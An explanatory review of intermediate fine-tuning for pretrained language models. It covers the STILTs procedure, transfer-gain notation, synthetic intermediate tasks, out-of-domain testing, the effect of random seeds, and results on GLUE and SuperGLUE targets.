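# Intermediate Fine-Tuning on Synthetic and Related Tasks: When It Helps, When It Harms, and What It Does Out of Domain

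## What is intermediate fine-tuning, and how is it done?

Intermediate fine-tuning means training a language model that was pretrained on general text on an auxiliary task, called the intermediate task, before training it on the task of interest, called the target task. Researchers use it mostly when labelled examples are scarce for the target task but plentiful or easy to make for a related one.

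A language model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. Pre-training repeats this over an enormous body of ordinary text. It needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the text. BERT (2018) learned largely by filling in hidden words, and GPT, from around the same time, by predicting the next word. To fine-tune the model for one task, researchers add a thin output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a text into one of the task's labels, then continue training on a much smaller set of labelled examples.

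The most common intermediate task in the early literature is natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise that several males are playing soccer entails that some men are playing a sport. The premise that a man is inspecting a uniform contradicts the hypothesis that he is asleep, and the premise that two men are smiling is neutral toward the hypothesis that they are laughing at some cats. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs in which the premises are photo captions and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. A later dataset, MNLI, has 393,000 training pairs with premises from ten kinds of source, including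 fiction and government reports.

Target tasks in this literature come largely from two benchmarks. GLUE (Wang, Singh et al., 2018) has nine English sentence-understanding tasks and averages their scores into one. SuperGLUE (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) has eight harder tasks and was introduced after the best system's score on GLUE (88.4) had passed the estimated human score (87.1).

### The procedure and its notation

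Suppose the target task is RTE, a GLUE entailment task with only about 2,500 training examples, and the intermediate task is MNLI. The recipe popularized by *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) is then as follows.

1. Start from the pre-trained weights, θ0.
2. Add an output layer with random weights (three outputs, for MNLI's three labels) and train the whole network on the intermediate task. Call the resulting weights θS, where S stands for "source", an older name for the intermediate task.
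3. Discard the output layer and keep the rest of the network.
4. Reset the optimiser. This is the algorithm that sets the size of each weight change, and it keeps a running record of past changes which, at this point, describes the wrong task.
5. Add a new random output layer (two outputs, for RTE) and train on the target task. Call the final weights θT.

The extra cost is one more round of fine-tuning, which is small beside the cost of pre-training.

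Discarding the output layer is necessary when the two tasks have different labels, but it makes sense even when the labels match. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) transferred a network from a large dataset of film reviews to a small one, both labelled positive or negative. Without transfer, the network classified 75.1% of the small dataset's test sentences correctly. When they copied every layer and froze it, accuracy fell to 73.6%. When they froze everything except a new output layer, accuracy rose to 78.8%, because the old output layer was too specific to the large dataset and the layers beneath it transferred better.

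Resetting the optimiser looks more like a convention. Bowman and colleagues (2015) instead kept the optimiser's state between stages, so that the second stage would begin with small steps and not wreck what the network had just learned. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that resetting the optimiser partway through training on ordinary text made the final loss worse. Neither result comes from comparing the three-stage procedure with and without a reset, so it is still unclear whether a reset helps there, and studies that don't say whether they reset the optimiser are harder to interpret.

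Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, write the two fine-tuning stages as two minimisations. With L for the loss on a task, and in the notation used here:

θS = arg min L_S(θ), starting from θ0

θT = arg min L_T(θ), starting from θS

Intermediate fine-tuning changes the weights from which training on the target task starts. The starting point affects the final weights because the loss surface of a deep network has many valleys, and fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data. If training always found the single best set of weights for the target, the intermediate stage would make no difference to the result. Mou and colleagues make this point about convex loss surfaces, which have one valley.

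The transfer gain measures whether the detour paid. Let A(S→T) be the target score of a model that went through both stages, and A(T) the score of a model that went straight from θ0 to the target. Then

transfer gain = A(S→T) − A(T)

and a value below zero is negative transfer. Some papers, including that of Lin and colleagues, divide this difference by A(T) and report a relative gain, so a rise from 80 to 84 counts as 4 points in one paper and 5% in another. How well the model does on the intermediate task does not enter the formula.

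The gain also depends on the test data used for the two scores, which can be in-domain (from the same distribution as the target task's training data) or out-of-domain (from a different distribution). The scores below are invented, and are for a model whose target task is entailment between sentences from news articles.

| Test set (invented scores) | Target task only | Intermediate task, then target | Transfer gain |
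|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (in-domain) | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Legal contracts (out-of-domain) | 66 | 63 | −3 |

Someone who tested only on news would recommend the intermediate stage, even though it would make the model worse on contracts. Pooling the test data does not help much. If nine tenths of the pooled set were news, the overall gain would be 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3 points, which would hide the 3-point loss on contracts.

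### Synthetic tasks, and what "related" means

A synthetic task is one whose examples come from a program or another model rather than from people. There are three common ways to make one.

A program can generate examples from rules. With two types of bracket, for instance, the string ([()][]) is well formed because every bracket that opens also closes. Stern and colleagues describe training on such strings, with many more bracket types, as a way to make a network track nested dependencies. Such data are unlimited and correct by construction, and they contain no human language.

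A program can also create training data by corrupting real text. Phang and colleagues took 600,000 sentences from a corpus of books, swapped two to four pairs of words at random in half of them, and trained models to tell the real sentences from the fakes. Because the program does the scrambling, no one has to label the sentences by hand. Some labels are presumably wrong, since a swap inside a list of nouns can leave a good sentence labeled "fake".

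A language model can also write the examples. *STraTA* (2021) fine-tunes T5, a text-generating model with three billion weights, on MNLI so that it produces a new sentence to fit a given sentence and a requested label. The generator makes 100 candidates per input. Because some candidates may not fit the requested label, the method keeps only those for which a separate classifier confidently predicts that label. The generator and the classifier were both trained on MNLI, so the filter will miss any error that both learned from it.

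Advice to choose a "related" intermediate task is common but ambiguous. Two tasks can involve the same skill, the same input and output format, or the same subject matter, and they can match in one of these ways while differing in another. SNLI and MNLI require the same judgement in the same format but differ in subject matter, because SNLI's premises are nearly all photo captions. In both MNLI and QQP (pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled for whether they mean the same), the model assigns a label to two short texts, but the judgement differs. QNLI, a GLUE task that Wang and colleagues made from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, uses the same Wikipedia passages as SQuAD, but the model only has to decide whether a given sentence contains the answer instead of giving the exact answer.

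In experiments by Mou and colleagues, transfer added about 6 points when the intermediate and target tasks had the same meaning. When the tasks shared only a format, as in transfer from sentiment to question type or from entailment to paraphrase, transferring the hidden layers did not help and even lowered the score by a few tenths of a point. These networks were small and had no pre-training beyond their word vectors, so a model pre-trained on billions of words may behave differently.

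### Four kinds of out-of-domain test

"Out-of-domain" is just as loose a term. It covers at least four kinds of test, and a model can pass one and fail another.

With **new subject matter**, the task stays the same but the texts come from other sources. MNLI has two test sets for measuring this, a "matched" one from the genres in its training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres.

In the new-language setting, the model trains on a task in one language and is tested on the same task in another. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one task in one language at a time, then measured the effect on other combinations of four benchmarks and eleven languages. This lets them separate the effect of changing the language from the effect of changing the task, which many studies don't distinguish.

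**Inputs on which shortcuts fail.** A shortcut is a surface cue, such as word overlap, that predicts the label in one dataset but not in general. Bowman and colleagues gave their models a premise in which a German shepherd bites a man in padded clothing, with the hypothesis that a man bit a dog, and every model answered "entailment". Another shortcut comes from crowd workers' writing habits, which can make the label predictable from the hypothesis alone. Wang and colleagues checked GLUE's hand-built diagnostic set for this shortcut by training two classifiers that saw only hypotheses. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the set, about what guessing among three labels would yield, so the shortcut doesn't work there.

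**New structure or length** means that every part of the input is familiar from training, but the input is longer, nests more deeply or combines the parts in a new way. Structural generalisation is success on such inputs. For example, a network trained on brackets nested four deep might be given brackets nested ten deep.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found that more than 30% of all studies tested generalisation across domains, and that structural and cross-lingual tests were the least common.

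Datasets also differ in ways that fit none of the four headings. A network that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 77.6% on SNLI's test set but only 46.7% on SICK, a smaller dataset with the same three labels. It labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, possibly because the two datasets' annotators received slightly different instructions. A low score on a new dataset can therefore come from differences in labelling as well as from a failure to generalise.

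### Neighbouring methods

Four other procedures resemble intermediate fine-tuning. Joint multi-task training uses the intermediate and target data at the same time and minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, so it never produces the weights θS as a separate starting point. Continued language-model training keeps the pre-training objective of predicting words but uses text from the target's field, without task labels. The working definition of mid-training in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) is a phase between pre-training and final fine-tuning that mixes specialised data with general text, such as 20% code and 80% web pages. It is shorter than pre-training and usually longer than fine-tuning. Pre-pretraining takes place before the model has seen any natural language and uses synthetic data such as bracket strings or, in *Logic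 Before Language* (2026), formal logical derivations.

The boundaries are blurry in practice, especially for mid-training. The term is recent. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and lists using large-scale synthetic data as one of the stage's aims. Mid-training mixtures often include tasks written as instructions with answers, which is close to training on an intermediate task mixed with many others.

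Comparisons across these methods also differ in whether they count the extra computation, which the transfer gain defined above does not. For pre-pretraining, this choice can determine whether the synthetic stage appears to help. Stern and colleagues found that adding a synthetic stage to a small, fixed amount of natural text (50 or 100 million tokens, roughly words) improved the model. But when total computation was fixed, a model with the synthetic stage never beat one trained only on natural text. An intermediate task usually takes much less computation, but the same question applies to it.

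### The idea before 2018

Reusing a trained network for a second task is an old technique. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) treated it as generally accepted that features learned for one language task help with related ones, and it described training several tasks jointly on shared layers. In the 2015 SNLI paper, Bowman and colleagues used a procedure close to the modern one, which they credited to a 1991 paper. They trained a network on SNLI, replaced the output layer and trained again on SICK, and accuracy on SICK rose from 71.3% to 80.8%. The same approach failed on another entailment dataset, which had only 800 training examples in an unfamiliar genre.

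Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, had the broader aim of training one encoder to turn any sentence into a vector useful for many tasks, much as image researchers reused networks trained on the photo collection ImageNet. Their encoder produced a vector u for the premise and v for the hypothesis, and a classifier predicted the NLI label from u, v, their element-wise product and their absolute difference. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained simple classifiers on its vectors for other tasks. These vectors consistently outperformed those from SkipThought, the leading method that learned from unlabelled text. However, higher NLI accuracy did not guarantee better transfer. One architecture scored 82.5% on SNLI and another 78.2%, but on the transfer tasks the first scored 82.1 and the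 second 83.1. The researchers suspected that the first had adapted too closely to the quirks of SNLI.

Bingel and Søgaard (2017), in *Identifying beneficial task relations for multi-task learning in deep neural networks*, studied which pairs of tasks to combine, a question this earlier work had left open. They took ten word-labelling tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and finding key phrases, and trained a small network jointly on each of the 90 ordered pairs of main and auxiliary tasks. The auxiliary task helped in 40 of them. They then tried to predict whether it would help or hurt from properties of the two datasets and from how the loss fell when the network trained on each task alone. With the best set of properties, the predictions were correct 78.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for always guessing the more common outcome.

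The learning curves were the most informative. Gains were more likely when the target task stopped improving early, about 20 to 30% of the way through training, while the auxiliary task was still improving. Bingel and Søgaard speculate that the auxiliary task pushes the network out of a poor solution where it would otherwise have stayed. Differences in dataset size predicted little. Differences in vocabulary between a task's training and test data also predicted little, which surprised them. They trained their networks on both tasks at once and kept the settings chosen for single tasks, so their findings do not carry over directly to training on one task after the other. Pre-trained models that could be fine-tuned whole arrived the following year, along with the first large tests of adding a labelled stage between pre-training and fine-tuning on the target task.

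## How much does it help on sentence-level tasks?

The 2018 STILTs study was the first broad test of intermediate fine-tuning on pre-trained models. An intermediate stage on MNLI raised the score on RTE, the small entailment dataset in GLUE, by more than 13 points. It added little on most other targets and seemed to lower the score on one. Later results have mostly followed the same pattern.

The scores themselves are out of date, but the difference that the extra fine-tuning stage makes is still of interest. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 on GLUE for a model with only 31 million weights, and quotes 84.7 for BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models.

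### The STILTs experiments

Phang and colleagues started from three pre-trained models. BERT (the larger version, with 24 layers and 340 million weights) and GPT are Transformers, the design behind today's language models. ELMo is an older recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. The researchers trained each model on one of four intermediate tasks: entailment with MNLI or with SNLI, question paraphrase with QQP, or the synthetic word-swap task, in which the model tells real sentences from scrambled ones. Then they fine-tuned it on each of the nine GLUE targets, with at most three passes through the data in each stage.

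Fine-tuning the large BERT on a small dataset is unstable. Changing only the random output layer or the order of examples can make the difference between a good model and one that only guesses. Phang and colleagues therefore ran BERT 20 times per condition on the smaller targets, which were RTE, CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?), MRPC (do these two sentences mean the same?) and STS (how close in meaning are they?). They reported the run that scored best on the development data, the labelled examples set aside for comparing models. WNLI, the smallest GLUE task, is uninformative here because no model reliably beat guessing and all received the same score.

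| Development score | No extra stage | MNLI | SNLI | QQP | Word swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE average | 80.8 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT, GLUE average | 75.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| ELMo, GLUE average | 63.8 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| BERT on RTE | 70.0 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 74.7 | 59.6 |
| BERT on CoLA | 62.1 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 52.4 |

MNLI was the best intermediate task for BERT, but nearly all of its benefit was on one target task, RTE, where the score rose by 13.4 points. That gain accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.6 points by which the nine-task average rose. Gains and losses on the other eight tasks almost cancelled out.

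Results were similar on the leaderboard's test set, whose labels are hidden. BERT's overall score rose from 80.4 to 81.8, then the highest on GLUE, and 1.1 of those 1.4 points came from RTE, which rose from 70.1 to 80.1. The higher score combines different procedures, because for each target task Phang and colleagues submitted whichever had worked best on the development data, including plain BERT with no intermediate training. Plain BERT had worked best for CoLA, so the rise there from 60.5 to 62.1 can't come from intermediate training. It may come from restarts, since they chose the submitted model for each small task from 100 runs.

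Phang and colleagues then cut the target training sets to 1,000 examples. With an MNLI stage, BERT's score rose from 69.0 to 82.7 on RTE but fell from 54.0 to 44.0 on CoLA. They conclude that the extra stage helps more when target data are scarce. That is true if one picks the best stage for each target separately, in which case BERT's average gain is 1.8 points with full data and 3.1 with 1,000 examples. But if MNLI is used for every target, the average gain shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.2 with at most 5,000 examples and 0.9 with at most 1,000. The choice of intermediate task therefore matters more when a practitioner has little data.

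### How much of this is noise?

The RTE results show how much scores can vary by chance. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, so limiting training sets to 5,000 examples doesn't change it. Yet plain BERT's best run scored 70.0 in the full-data table and 74.0 in the table with the limit, a gap of 11 answers on RTE's 277-example development set. After the MNLI stage, the score was 83.4 in both tables, so the same experiment shows a gain of 13.4 points in the first table and 9.4 in the second.

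Keeping the best of 20 runs also changes what the comparison measures, because it hides failed runs, and preventing failures seems to be part of how the extra stage helps. If F(x) is the probability that a single run scores x or less, the best of n independent runs scores x or less with probability F(x)ⁿ. The expected best score therefore rises with the number of runs and with the spread between them, even when the average stays the same. In an invented example, suppose that 40% of plain runs fail and score 53 while the rest average 70, and that with the extra stage no run fails and the average is 72. The extra stage then raises the expected score of a single run by 8.8 points. If successful runs vary with a standard deviation of 2, it raises the expected best of 20 runs by only about 2.5 points.

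Phang and colleagues counted BERT's degenerate runs, meaning those that ended near chance, when there were at most 5,000 target examples. On SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the count fell from five of 20 runs to one after the MNLI stage. On STS it fell from two to none. Scores on CoLA also varied less, though the best run did not improve. Some researchers have since proposed that more stable training explains the gains.

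The number of runs can matter as much as the method. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the same large BERT 625 times on each of several small GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. The best run reached 77.3 on RTE and 67.6 on CoLA, compared with the 70.0 and 62.1 that Phang and colleagues had reported for plain BERT. Part of the increase may come from scoring each run many times during training, which gives it more chances of a high score. Together, seeds and frequent scoring raised CoLA by 5.5 points, more than twice the loss after MNLI in the table above. The best RTE score was still 6.1 points below the 83.4 reached after MNLI.

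Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, repeated the MNLI stage in a way that avoids most of these problems. They corrected an optimiser fault that causes many degenerate runs, averaged over 20 runs, and chose settings on one half of the development data and measured scores on the other. RTE rose from 69.5 to 81.8, with a standard deviation between runs of about two points, and CoLA rose from 63.0 to 63.9. The gain on RTE is therefore real and large, but the loss on CoLA with full training data was probably not real. No one has rechecked the ten-point loss with 1,000 examples as carefully.

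Newer models still have this problem. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds per task. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on QQP, which has 364,000 training examples, but 18.2 on SuperGLUE's copy of RTE, where the mean was 69.6. Three good runs at 84.5 and two that always predicted the rarer label, which scores about 47, would produce these RTE figures.

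### A larger study with smaller gains

Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, tried many more intermediate tasks. They built 53 sentence encoders and, for each of the nine GLUE tasks, either fine-tuned each encoder or trained a classifier on top of it, which produced 477 models. They pre-trained some of the encoders on another task instead of language modelling, and none of those tasks did better than language modelling. For the rest, they added an intermediate stage to BERT-base or ELMo. The intermediate tasks were the nine GLUE tasks, translation from English into German or Russian, generating the next sentence of a text, generating a reply to a Reddit comment, and choosing the connective, such as "but" or "so", that joins two clauses. They also tried three mixtures of these tasks.

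Without an extra training stage, BERT-base averaged 78.8. Only three of the 14 single tasks raised that average: MNLI (79.6), STS (79.4) and QQP (79.1). The other 11 lowered it, and translation into German lowered it the most, to 73.9. Tasks with more data did not always help more, since STS raised the average with about 7,000 examples while QNLI lowered it with over 100,000.

Most of these differences are too small to trust individually. Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and when they trained plain BERT five times, its average score had a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7, nearly as large as MNLI's gain of 0.8. The half-point losses after CoLA, SST or MRPC are no more certain. The losses of three to five points after translation and the two other text-generating tasks are far larger than this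 variation. The average gain after MNLI again comes entirely from RTE, which rose from 69.7 to 76.9. On the hidden test data, the MNLI-trained model scored 77.1, slightly below the published result for BERT-base with no extra stage, which the team attributed partly to limited tuning.

Chance and differences in tuning are more likely causes of the smaller gain than model size. Phang and colleagues also tried BERT-base, and intermediate training on MNLI raised its average from 79.2 to 81.1.

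The SuperGLUE paper applied the recipe only to the four tasks where it was expected to work. The model trained on MNLI before three of them (RTE, a second entailment task, and a set of yes/no questions) and on a multiple-choice task about everyday situations before the fourth, a test of cause and effect. All four scores rose, and the benchmark average went from 69.0 to 71.5. The other four tasks got no extra stage, so the result can't show how often adding one does harm.

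| BERT before and after an MNLI stage | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, large model, best of 20 runs | 70.0 → 83.4 | 62.1 → 59.8 |
| Phang and colleagues, base model | 68.6 → 79.1 | 55.2 → 59.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, base model, one run | 69.7 → 76.9 | 56.6 → 56.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, large model, mean of 20 runs | 69.5 → 81.8 | 63.0 → 63.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, SuperGLUE test data, large model | 71.6 → 79.0 | not a target |

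RTE scores rise by 7 to 13 points in every row. CoLA scores change by a few points in either direction, as we would expect if fine-tuning on MNLI first had no effect on them.

### Why did swapped words hurt BERT and help ELMo?

The word-swap task lowered BERT's average by 3.4 points but raised ELMo's by 3.1. Phang and colleagues took the task's sentences from a corpus that BERT and GPT had already trained on, so that only the task would be new to those two models.

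With ELMo, the task raised CoLA from 15.6 to 27.3, the largest gain on any target, but with BERT it lowered CoLA by 9.7 points and RTE by 10.4. One would expect a gain on CoLA, because the task was modelled on earlier work about grammatical acceptability.

Phang and colleagues offer an explanation for GPT's average gain of 1.2 points. BERT's pre-training includes classifying whether one sentence follows another, so BERT already has a special input position where it gathers information about the whole text. GPT has no such position and must use the last word's position instead. Any classification task, even one as artificial as spotting swapped words, would train GPT to use that position. The explanation may be part of the answer, but it would explain only why BERT didn't gain, not why it lost 3.4 points. GPT's gain also depended on the continued word prediction that its fine-tuning normally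 includes. When Phang and colleagues left that out, the word-swap stage lowered GPT's average from 75.3 to 74.9.

Much of ELMo's gain may come from repairing a poor set-up, which almost any further training would have done. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned all of ELMo's weights, to match the treatment of BERT and GPT, and added very little on top. The usual practice is to freeze ELMo and train a further network above it. Wang and colleagues froze ELMo in the Sesame Street study, and it averaged 70.5 even when the added network was random and untrained. The fully fine-tuned ELMo averaged 63.8 and scored 50.9 on RTE, below the 53 from always choosing the more common label. The word-swap stage raised its average to 66.9, still 3.6 points below the frozen ELMo.

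BERT had more to lose from the word-swap stage. With 1,000 MNLI training examples, the large BERT normally scored 69.7, but its best run after that stage scored 35.3, about the same as guessing among three labels. The stage must have damaged something BERT had before, because merely teaching it nothing useful would not lower the score that far. Wang and colleagues found a similar split with translation, which lowered BERT's score by almost five points but slightly raised the frozen ELMo's. They suspect forgetting, which freezing would prevent in ELMo. But freezing can't have protected ELMo in the STILTs study, where all its weights were free to change. GPT's score in the same 1,000-example test rose from 55.7 to 74.6, which none of these explanations predicts.

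It is also possible that few GLUE targets need the skill that the word-swap task trains. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which RoBERTa, pre-trained on text with shuffled words, did almost as well on GLUE as a model pre-trained on normal text. If word order adds so little on GLUE, practice at noticing wrong order can't add much either. That would explain BERT's lack of improvement but, again, not the damage.

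The experiment can't show whether the problem was that the data were synthetic. The word-swap task was the only synthetic task of the four, but it was also the only one with a single sentence as input, while most GLUE targets have two. Phang and colleagues did not run a control task to separate these differences.

### Training on both tasks at once

A model can also be trained on MNLI and RTE together instead of in sequence. Phang and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT, which scored 54.2 on RTE after training on RTE alone, 70.4 after MNLI followed by RTE, and 68.6 after training on both together. They concluded that joint training seemed the worse method. These figures come from single runs, and the same paper elsewhere reports 57.8 for training on RTE alone.

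*When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning* (Weller, Seppi and Gardner, 2022) compared the two methods on every pair of GLUE tasks with five seeds each, using a compressed version of RoBERTa. Multi-task learning did better when the target task had fewer examples than the other task, and intermediate fine-tuning did better when it had more. This rule was correct for 49 of the 53 pairs with a statistically significant difference. MNLI with RTE was one of the four exceptions, so the STILTs result for that pair held up, but Weller and colleagues would recommend multi-task learning for most small targets.

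Some GLUE evaluations now routinely include an MNLI stage for the small target tasks. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) lists separate settings for eight GLUE tasks and starts three of them, RTE, MRPC and STS, from a model already trained on MNLI. The resulting GLUE averages include the benefit of this intermediate stage, so comparing them with scores from plain fine-tuning wrongly credits that benefit to the newer model's pre-training.

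## Which intermediate tasks help a target, and which harm it?

The clearest benefit so far came from one pairing, training on MNLI before RTE. In 2020, two groups tested many intermediate tasks with many targets to find out what makes a pairing work. They agree that targets with little data gain most, but disagree about how much the amount of intermediate data matters.

In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one of 11 intermediate tasks and then on one of ten target tasks, eight of them from SuperGLUE. They ran every combination three times.

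| Intermediate task | What the model does | Training examples | Mean transfer gain over ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | picks the likely cause or effect of events in a blog post | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | picks the most plausible continuation of a story | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | answers multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge | 9,741 | +1.9 |
| MNLI | judges entailment | 392,702 | +0.7 |
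| SciTail | judges entailment between science statements | 23,596 | +0.2 |
| SST-2 | labels film reviews positive or negative | 67,349 | −0.4 |
| QA-SRL | answers questions about the verbs in a sentence | 44,837 | −1.3 |
| QAMR | answers questions about any relation in a sentence | 73,561 | −1.8 |
| QQP | spots questions with the same meaning | 363,846 | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA | answers multiple-choice questions about social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
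| CCG tagging | gives each word a detailed grammatical category | 38,015 | −9.9 |

Only 43 of the 110 pairs show a gain, a slightly smaller share than the 40 of 90 that Bingel and Søgaard found with small networks. The averages depend heavily on a few targets. Three of the ten targets account for about four fifths of the total gain from Cosmos QA. CB, an entailment task with 57 development examples, lost 31 points after QQP, which accounts for 3.1 points of QQP's 7.1-point average loss.

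Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that the best intermediate tasks require complex reasoning, but later work questioned this explanation. SocialIQA already fit it poorly, because its effect was among the worst even though it has the same multiple-choice format as CommonsenseQA and Cosmos QA and also requires common sense.

Two datasets served as both intermediate task and target, which gives a rough sense of how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Training twice on CommonsenseQA lowered the score on that dataset by 1.6 points, and training twice on Cosmos QA lowered the score on that one by 0.4 points, although the extra stage added no new data.

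### Did the harmful tasks make the model forget?

The same study fine-tuned every model on 25 probing tasks, small tests each meant to isolate one linguistic skill, such as tagging parts of speech or working out what a pronoun refers to. It then checked whether the models that did well on a given probe also did well on a given target.

Only three of the sentence-level probes correlated with target scores. They test whether the model can detect two neighbouring words being swapped, a word being replaced by another of the same type, and two clauses being swapped. All three resemble RoBERTa's pre-training task of restoring hidden words. For the replaced-word and swapped-clause probes, nearly all of the correlation came from harmful intermediate tasks. The replaced-word score fell by 4.1 points after SocialIQA, 3.6 after CCG tagging and 2.5 after QQP, but changed by no more than 0.2 after the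 helpful tasks Cosmos QA and HellaSwag. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that forgetting is part of the reason the harmful tasks lowered target scores.

The evidence for forgetting is indirect. Intermediate training on SocialIQA, CCG tagging or QQP lowered scores on most of the 25 probes, so many probe scores would correlate with the target scores even if the target tasks didn't need the skills being probed. Some of the worst scores probably come from failed training on the probe rather than forgetting. After QQP, accuracy on the part-of-speech probe fell from 98.1 to 0.7, but a model that had only forgotten the parts of speech should be able to relearn them from the probe's training data.

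### How failed runs distort the averages

Suppose that successful runs score g, degenerate runs score c, and a share p of runs fail. The expected mean is then g − p(g − c). If an extra stage changes the share of failures from p₀ to p₁ but leaves successful runs exactly as good as before, the measured transfer gain is

(p₀ − p₁)(g − c)

The measured effect can be positive or negative. If successful runs score 85 and failed runs score 50, one failure in three runs lowers the mean by almost 12 points, which is more than the largest gain for any of the 110 pairs of intermediate and target tasks (10.1 points).

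Semantic role labelling, a probe in which the model identifies who did what to whom, seems to show the effect in both directions. RoBERTa averaged 61.9 on it without an intermediate stage and 93.2 after MNLI. Two runs at 93 and one at zero average 62, so the apparent 31-point gain is probably due to one failed baseline run. After QQP the average was zero, so all three runs failed. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that degenerate runs occurred on this probe. They found that intermediate training usually made such runs rarer, but QQP and SocialIQA made them more common.

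A mean over three runs can therefore overstate both the benefit and the harm of an intermediate task in a typical run, while the best-of-20 scores in the STILTs study can understate both. In work on BERT, QQP raised the GLUE average by a fraction of a point, so its bad result with RoBERTa-large may have more to do with that model's instability than with paraphrase detection.

### Size of the target's training set

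Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, varied the amount of data. Using BERT-base, they tested every pair of 33 datasets, 11 each for classification, question answering and labelling individual words. They tested each pair with all the data for both tasks, with only 1,000 target examples, and with only 1,000 examples for each task. When the target had 1,000 examples, they averaged over 20 runs.

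The table gives the relative gain from the best intermediate task of the same class, averaged over the 11 targets.

| Intermediate data → target data | Classification | Question answering | Word labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| all → all | 6.3% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| all → 1,000 | 56.9% | 63.3% | 20.9% |
| 1,000 → 1,000 | 23.7% | 49.3% | 10.2% |

The direction of the effect is clear, but the percentages make the method look better than it is. They are calculated using the best available intermediate task, chosen after the results were known, and are relative to baselines that can be very low. With 1,000 examples, BERT scored 26.8 on SQuAD-1, and after training on SQuAD-2 it scored 86.5. That one target accounts for about 20 of the 63.3 percentage points for question answering. Since SQuAD-2 is an extension of SQuAD-1, the extra stage mostly restored data that the experiment had withheld.

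An intermediate task picked at random helps much less. In Vu and colleagues' full-data results for 110 pairs of different classification tasks, intermediate training raised the target task's score in 59 pairs, lowered it in 42 and left it unchanged in 9. Most of the differences were small.

The RoBERTa study did not vary the size of the target sets, but its ten targets differ widely in size.

| Target task | Training examples | Score without extra stage | Largest gain | Largest loss |
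|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | 250 | 99.1 | none | −31.0 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 400 | 86.0 | +8.7 | −20.7 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 554 | 67.3 | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 2,490 | 83.5 | +5.1 | −18.2 |
| MultiRC (questions on a paragraph) | 5,100 | 47.4 | +10.1 | −10.6 |
| WiC (word senses) | 5,428 | 70.5 | +2.5 | −6.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 9,427 | 86.6 | +1.4 | −10.6 |
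| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 74.0 | +0.4 | −12.0 |
| Cosmos QA | 25,588 | 81.9 | none | −9.1 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 100,730 | 86.0 | +0.2 | −12.4 |

For target tasks with more than about 9,000 training examples, no intermediate task added more than 1.4 points. A large target dataset didn't prevent large losses, though. ReCoRD has 100,000 training examples and still lost 12.4 points after intermediate training on SocialIQA.

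### Headroom left in the baseline

A model that already scores 99.1 on CB can gain at most 0.9 points there. Room for improvement limits the gain but does not predict it. CommonsenseQA had 26 points of room and gained 0.4 at best, while COPA had 14 and gained 8.7, or about nine questions on its 100-question development set.

Fine-tuning on MNLI before RTE helped stronger models less. It raised RTE scores from 60.6 to 77.6 for BERT-base in the experiments of Vu and colleagues, from 70.0 to 83.4 for BERT-large in the STILTs study, and from 83.5 to 86.6 for RoBERTa-large. The gains shrank partly because the stronger models had fewer errors left to remove. But the MNLI stage also removed a smaller share of the errors for RoBERTa-large (19%) than for BERT-base (43%) or BERT-large (45%). RoBERTa had probably already learned some of what models learn from MNLI during its longer pre-training.

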